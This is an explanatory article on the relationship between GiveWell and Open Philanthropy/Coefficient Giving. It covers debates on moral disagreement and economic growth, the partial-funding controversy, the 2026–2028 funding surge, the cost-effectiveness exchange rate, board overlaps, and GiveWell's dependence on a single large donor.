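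When GiveWell announced its wider research plans in 2019, its staff explained how its work differed from Open Philanthropy's. They said GiveWell's main work was still to assess each grant intensively and critically. It would consider more kinds of evidence but keep publishing its full reasoning. Open Philanthropy focused on choosing causes and then program officers, and relied heavily on those officers to find the hits. It shared its findings but did not try to let outsiders follow every decision. GiveWell would also keep to helping people alive today, and did not expect to take up animal welfare or causes explicitly about the long-term future. The Liberian grant is a good example of this approach, since GiveWell's researchers looked closely at one program and helped decide how to monitor it.

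GiveWell and Open Philanthropy also handle moral disagreement differently. Open Philanthropy divides its money among causes that different moral outlooks favor, an approach it calls worldview diversification. The host of Clearer Thinking suggested that GiveWell try something similar. Hassenfeld answered that the categories were hard to separate cleanly. He added that GiveWell had come to value health more relative to income, and that a fixed share for income programs would force it to make grants it believed did less good.

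Hassenfeld went further in a 2023 interview, *Elie Hassenfeld on two big-picture critiques of GiveWell's approach* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He said GiveWell was not trying to add value by being "particularly good philosophically" and that philosophy was not part of its comparative advantage. Ideally, he said, it would offer different programs to donors with different values and let them choose. He was discussing whether to measure charities by how happy they make people, not longtermism or AI. He also rated GiveWell's work on moral weights, which it uses to compare saving a life with raising income, as much less mature than its estimates of how many deaths a program prevents.

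### The case for economic growth

Some critics think GiveWell should have gone much further into policy. In a 2020 essay, *Growth and the case against randomista development*, Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead argued that donors who want to help the poor should try to raise economic growth. ("Randomistas" are development economists who rely on randomized trials.) Average income is among the best predictors of how long and how well people live. Two centuries ago nearly everyone was poor, and the countries that escaped poverty did so by becoming more productive, in many cases before the health programs GiveWell funds existed. GiveWell's charities probably help growth a little, but GiveWell didn't choose them for that purpose, so they are probably not the best way to achieve it. A think tank that improved a poor country's economic policy might do far more good.

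Wiblin read Hassenfeld one of their calculations. They assumed 40,000 economists worldwide at $150,000 each, or $6 billion in total. China's faster growth from 1977 onward added $14 trillion in output. They argued that if all the economists' work over fifty years had raised the chance that China would change its strategy by just four percentage points, it would have been more cost-effective than the antipoverty program they used for comparison.

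Four percent of $14 trillion is $560 billion. If the $6 billion is a yearly cost, fifty years come to $300 billion, so each dollar returned a little under two dollars. GiveWell's bar for funding was then ten times as much good per dollar as giving cash to very poor people. On the crude assumption that a dollar of Chinese output is worth the same as a dollar of such cash, economists would have had to raise the chance by about 21 percentage points to clear the bar. Hillebrandt and Halstead thought the true influence was well above four points, and they counted only one country, so the calculation does not refute them. The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can observe.

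Hassenfeld accepted much of the criticism. GiveWell had talked with Lant Pritchett, an economist who champions this view, and had looked at some organizations that work on growth without becoming optimistic about any of them. He called that work too shallow for such an important idea, and said an ideal GiveWell would have spent a year on the question or paid Hillebrandt and Halstead to do so. He attributed the gap to GiveWell's history of studying a narrow range of programs in great depth, which was in some ways its greatest institutional strength and "maybe our greatest institutional weakness." It had been less effective at engaging with ideas outside that range.

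He still had three objections. Most importantly, he saw no clear consensus on what poor countries should do beyond some basic principles, and economists disagreed about how well past advice had worked. Growth was also not neglected, since the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, Washington think tanks and many academics already worked on it. Finally, pushing a country toward the wrong policy could do real harm.

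Wiblin replied that some policies, such as those that cause hyperinflation, are clearly disastrous, and donors could at least help to prevent them. Hassenfeld suspected that the governments responsible would be the hardest to influence, because leaders who pursue a policy everyone knows is ruinous are probably not acting in their people's interest, and a philanthropist can do little about that. Wiblin largely agreed. When Wiblin read out the calculation about China, Hassenfeld said one could argue much the same about basic discoveries in medicine, and that he did not know how to use such arguments to decide what to fund next.

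His point about neglect is the weakest of these. Malaria has large funders too. In 2021 he listed the Global Fund and the American and British governments alongside GiveWell's donors, and GiveWell kept paying for nets because the next dollar still saved lives. We can't tell what another dollar would do for growth by counting the institutions that work on it, and by his own account GiveWell had not looked closely enough to know. His doubts about tractability are more convincing. He said he had "absolutely no idea" what to fund to improve growth in any particular country, and the critics' historical argument does not identify a specific grant to make.

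He proposed paying people to study the question for a while and seeing what they found. In 2020 he had already said GiveWell intended to get to the topic of economic growth at some point. In 2023 he expected that, with more staff, GiveWell would be in a much better position to engage with such ideas by 2028.

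## Funding and board ties between the two organizations up to 2026

### The argument over splitting

The amount of money Good Ventures directs to GiveWell's recommendations partly determines how many new questions GiveWell can take up. People were already arguing about that amount before the separation. At the end of 2015, GiveWell advised Good Ventures to give GiveWell's top charities part of the money they could use and leave the rest to other donors, a policy known as splitting.

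Good Ventures planned to give away around $10 billion, which seemed enough to fund everything. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Ben Hoffman reviewed the reasons he had found for it not to do so and rejected most of them.

The main reason was how other donors would react. Suppose a charity can use $100 million for nets and small donors would give $40 million. If Good Ventures promises to fill whatever gap remains, it pays $60 million, and another $1,000 from a small donor buys no extra nets but only saves Good Ventures $1,000. Donors who notice this may give elsewhere, leaving Good Ventures to pay the whole $100 million. If Good Ventures commits a fixed $50 million instead, every small gift buys nets, but $10 million worth of nets will go unbought unless small donors give more.

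Hoffman saw no reason to treat other donors as opponents when they had not tried to take advantage of Good Ventures. He also thought Good Ventures' fair share, given its wealth, would be more than 80% rather than half.

GiveWell also had an ethical worry that a promise to fill every funding gap would deceive small donors, who would see its published cost per life saved and assume their gifts saved lives at that price. Hoffman replied that if donors took those figures at face value, GiveWell must think it had already misled them. His reply doesn't address donors who treat $4,000 per life as a rough guess but still care whether their gifts buy any bed nets at all.

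Hoffman's point about scale is harder to answer. He argued that if GiveWell's cost estimates were right, either a few billion dollars could wipe out major categories of disease in poor countries or the cost per life saved would rise steeply long before that. According to GiveWell, malaria kills around 600,000 people a year. GiveWell estimated that its large Congolese net grant would prevent one death per $4,100, and at that rate preventing all malaria deaths would cost about $2.5 billion a year. The cost would recur because nets wear out, so $10 billion would last only four years. The cost per death prevented would also probably rise well before every death was prevented, so Good Ventures had more reason to be careful than Hoffman allowed.

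GiveWell discussed partial funding again in a 2016 post, which warned of "whiplash" if Good Ventures withdrew. Hoffman was unconvinced. He suggested offering refunds to donors who had given because they believed money was scarce and now felt misled. He also saw the advice to split funding as a sign that GiveWell was not independent enough. He thought GiveWell should either separate fully from the organization advising Good Ventures or admit that its recommendations came from people who were in effect Good Ventures staff.

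The organizations did separate in 2017. Coefficient Giving has since come close to following another of Hoffman's proposals, that a large funder should give money to others until its last dollar and theirs do about equal good.

### From $100 million a year to billions

In October 2023 Open Philanthropy, GiveWell's largest donor, committed $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations over three years. GiveWell had already warned that it expected less from Open Philanthropy, and it did not expect the support to continue past 2025. GiveWell raised $355 million in 2023, down from a then-record total of over $600 million in 2022.

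Funding continued at a level nobody had planned for. Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving, had committed more than $1 billion in partnership with Good Ventures by December 2025, which puts the total before 2023 at over $700 million.

| Period | Commitment | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | Over $700 million in total | Regular support since Open Philanthropy began |
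| 2023 | $100 million | Lower assets, and better opportunities elsewhere |
| 2024 | $100 million | Unchanged, second year of the same commitment |
| 2025 | $100 million | Unchanged, third year |
| 2026, set in December 2025 | $175 million | Higher assets, and a more favorable view of GiveWell's grants |
| 2026, revised in July | $1 billion | Much higher expectations of future giving |
| 2027, set in November 2026 | $1.5 billion for core grantmaking | The same expectations, and the founders' wish to give faster |
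| 2027 and 2028 together, set in November 2026 | $2 billion for malaria | Many deaths that cheap tools can prevent |

The rise to $175 million followed a roughly 50% increase in Good Ventures' available assets since the end of 2023. It also followed a change in how Coefficient Giving compares GiveWell's grants with its own.

### An exchange rate for doing good

GiveWell and Coefficient Giving each have a cost-effectiveness bar, the minimum estimated good per dollar that a grant must reach, but they use different units. GiveWell measures in multiples of a fixed benchmark, while Coefficient Giving's unit is the value of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For Coefficient Giving, a bar of 2,000 means saving a year of healthy life for $50, and a bar of 1,000 means saving one for $100.

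To convert between the two, researchers on both sides estimated the value of a sample of each other's grants. They mostly agreed about GiveWell's grants. For Coefficient Giving's grants, its own estimates were about 1.27 times GiveWell's in 2022 and roughly three times as high in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025). GiveWell was more sceptical about how often policy campaigns succeed and how long their effects last.

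Coefficient Giving gave both teams' views equal weight and raised its adjustment in GiveWell's favor from 1.18 to 1.6, or about 36%. It also raised its estimate of the health share of GiveWell's benefits from 50% to 77%. Because it values health 25% more highly, relative to income, than GiveWell does, this added about 6%. Together the two changes increased its estimate of the value of GiveWell's grants by 44%.

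Conditions had not changed in the villages that received the money. Much of the case for the new support rested on a judgment about whose guesses to trust, and Coefficient Giving warned against taking the estimates literally. GiveWell gives such comparisons less weight because estimates for speculative work depend heavily on assumptions that are hard to check.

On the new exchange rate, a bar of 2,000 at Coefficient Giving equaled about 9 times GiveWell's benchmark. In 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered its bar to 1,000, or about 4.5 times the benchmark, and GiveWell lowered its own from 8 times the benchmark to 6. By this measure, the weakest grant GiveWell would make was still about a third better than the weakest at Coefficient Giving, so moving money to GiveWell would do more good until the two bars met.

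### The surge

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. It did so mainly because it expected Good Ventures and others to give far more in later years, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). When many funders arrive at once, the cheapest ways to save lives are fully funded first, so money does more good if some of it comes early. Charities also need time to hire people and expand into new regions before they can use much larger sums.

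AI was a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures generally expect that very powerful AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid. In that case, money set aside for global health would do more good if spent now than later.

Coefficient Giving acknowledged that much of the expected funding depended on "some extremely volatile assets", which it did not name, and might never appear. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, pointed to a possible source of such money that September. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger predicted AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic went public in November, according to the Associated Press.

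GiveWell had been preparing to spend more. Its research team had grown from 38 to 79 people in two years, according to *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026). GiveWell estimated that lowering its bar to 6 might allow around $90 million in additional grants in 2026. It also promised to tell donors if it ever had so much money that they would do better to give elsewhere.

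Coefficient Giving had described the $1 billion as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state." Four months later, Otis Reid (2026) announced an even larger sum for 2027 on behalf of Coefficient Giving in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. He gave largely the same reasons, but put more emphasis on Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster.

By November 30, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants that year, worth a total of $373.4 million. This was faster than it had expected, since the previous December it had doubted that GiveWell could use even $175 million in 2026. But more than $600 million of the year's commitment remained unspent.

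### GiveWell as the grantmaker

Coefficient Giving has usually paid charities directly on GiveWell's recommendation, and it could approve or reject each grant. It will instead give the $2 billion for malaria to GiveWell, which will make the grants itself.

Some of the malaria money will go through the Malaria Impact Accelerator, a partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programs. The accelerator will focus on fewer countries than the Global Fund's ordinary grants do, and on ones where malaria is worse. It will support only programs that clear GiveWell's bar. It starts small, with a first round of nearly $55 million, which the fund's board expected to approve in mid-December, according to the Global Fund's *Global Fund and GiveWell Join Forces to Accelerate Progress Against Malaria* (2026). GiveWell can also use the money for grants to other organizations.

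In October, GiveWell set a target of at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 through 2032. Coefficient Giving has promised four fifths of that minimum, all of it in the first two years. The arrangement gives GiveWell more freedom over individual grants but makes it more dependent on a single donor for the program as a whole.

### Operating costs and board seats

GiveWell lets no single donor pay more than 20% of its operating costs in a given year, so it could lose any one donor and still cover at least 80% of those costs. If someone gives more than that without restrictions, GiveWell can pass the excess on as grants or save some of it to cover 20% of a later year's costs.

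GiveWell spent $23 million on operations in the year to January 2026, so Coefficient Giving could contribute at most $4.6 million under the 20% cap. It contributed about $40,000, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*. The cap does not apply to the money GiveWell directs to charities, which makes up nearly all of Coefficient Giving's support.

The boards still overlap. In a statement updated in December 2025, GiveWell (2017) said that Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, sits on GiveWell's board, and that Hassenfeld sits on Coefficient Giving's Board of Managers. A later, secondhand list of that board includes Tuna, Moskovitz, Berger, Karnofsky and Divesh Makan, but not Hassenfeld. He may have left during 2026, or the list may be incomplete. GiveWell's statement is better evidence because it comes from Hassenfeld's own organization, but it is a year old.

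His seat matters because Coefficient Giving's board decides how much money goes to GiveWell's recommendations. The board approved the $175 million for 2026 on December 8, 2025, the same month GiveWell listed him as a member. GiveWell did not say in its announcement whether he took part in the decision. If he did, he had an obvious conflict of interest.

### Shares in AI companies for mosquito nets

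In October 2026, Coefficient Giving said it would immediately donate any equity it received from its impact investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, the charity Tuna chose for her largest gift in 2011. It makes these investments to advance its work on safety, because some of that work happens inside companies.

The pledge is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy credible. A funder that owned part of an AI company would profit from weak regulation of it. Because the shares would be given away, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures would, by default, keep a stake in the companies it funds this way. Against Malaria Foundation warned donors in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that the pledge would produce no cash for some time and that its value was uncertain.

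The pledge removes the conflict of interest created by shares from Coefficient Giving's own impact investments. A broader conflict remains because Coefficient Giving's plans for global health still depend on much larger fortunes, whose value may rise and fall with the AI industry. The shares will go straight to the foundation, so if they become valuable, GiveWell will have to account for that money when it decides how many more nets other donors should buy.

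### Can GiveWell say no to its largest donor?

Until recently, GiveWell could answer concerns about its dependence on Coefficient Giving by pointing to its other donors. In the year to January 2026, it raised $616 million, of which individuals and family foundations gave $516 million, or 84%. Coefficient Giving gave 16%, down from about 28% in 2023. GiveWell had expected to lose that support and had raised more than ever from its other donors.

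But the 84% figure is from a year before the surge. If other donors gave $516 million again in 2026, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would be about two thirds of the total. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a commenter who remained a GiveWell fan and donor wrote that the concentration of power "just got much worse," though other donors could reduce it.

A donor that large can influence GiveWell without giving orders. GiveWell has hired researchers in the expectation of more money, and Tuna helps govern it. Its managers might hesitate to publish something that embarrassed her foundation, or might favor programs they thought she would like.

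There is some evidence against this. GiveWell's researchers rated a sample of Coefficient Giving's own grants at about a third of the value Coefficient Giving's staff gave them, and Coefficient Giving published the disagreement and moved its estimates toward GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving also has a practical reason to want GiveWell to be independent, because it is trying to give away money faster than its own staff can evaluate grants, and GiveWell would be little help with that if it told Tuna what she wanted to hear. Berger sees some further value in GiveWell's safer, better-tested grants as a balance to Coefficient Giving's riskier ones, although Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already captures this.

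Sudden changes in funding are a more immediate problem for GiveWell than pressure over particular grants. In three years GiveWell went from expecting to lose this funder to planning around billions of dollars from it, largely because the outlook for Good Ventures' assets had changed. A fall in the value of those assets could reverse this just as quickly. GiveWell would then have to raise its bar for funding programs and turn down some it had helped to expand. Neither the 20% cap nor different board members would prevent that.

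GiveWell tries to start each year with enough money for that year's grants, which gives it some protection. It began 2025 with $413 million available, almost as much as it directed that year. But its malaria plan runs through 2032, while Coefficient Giving's malaria commitment ends in 2028.
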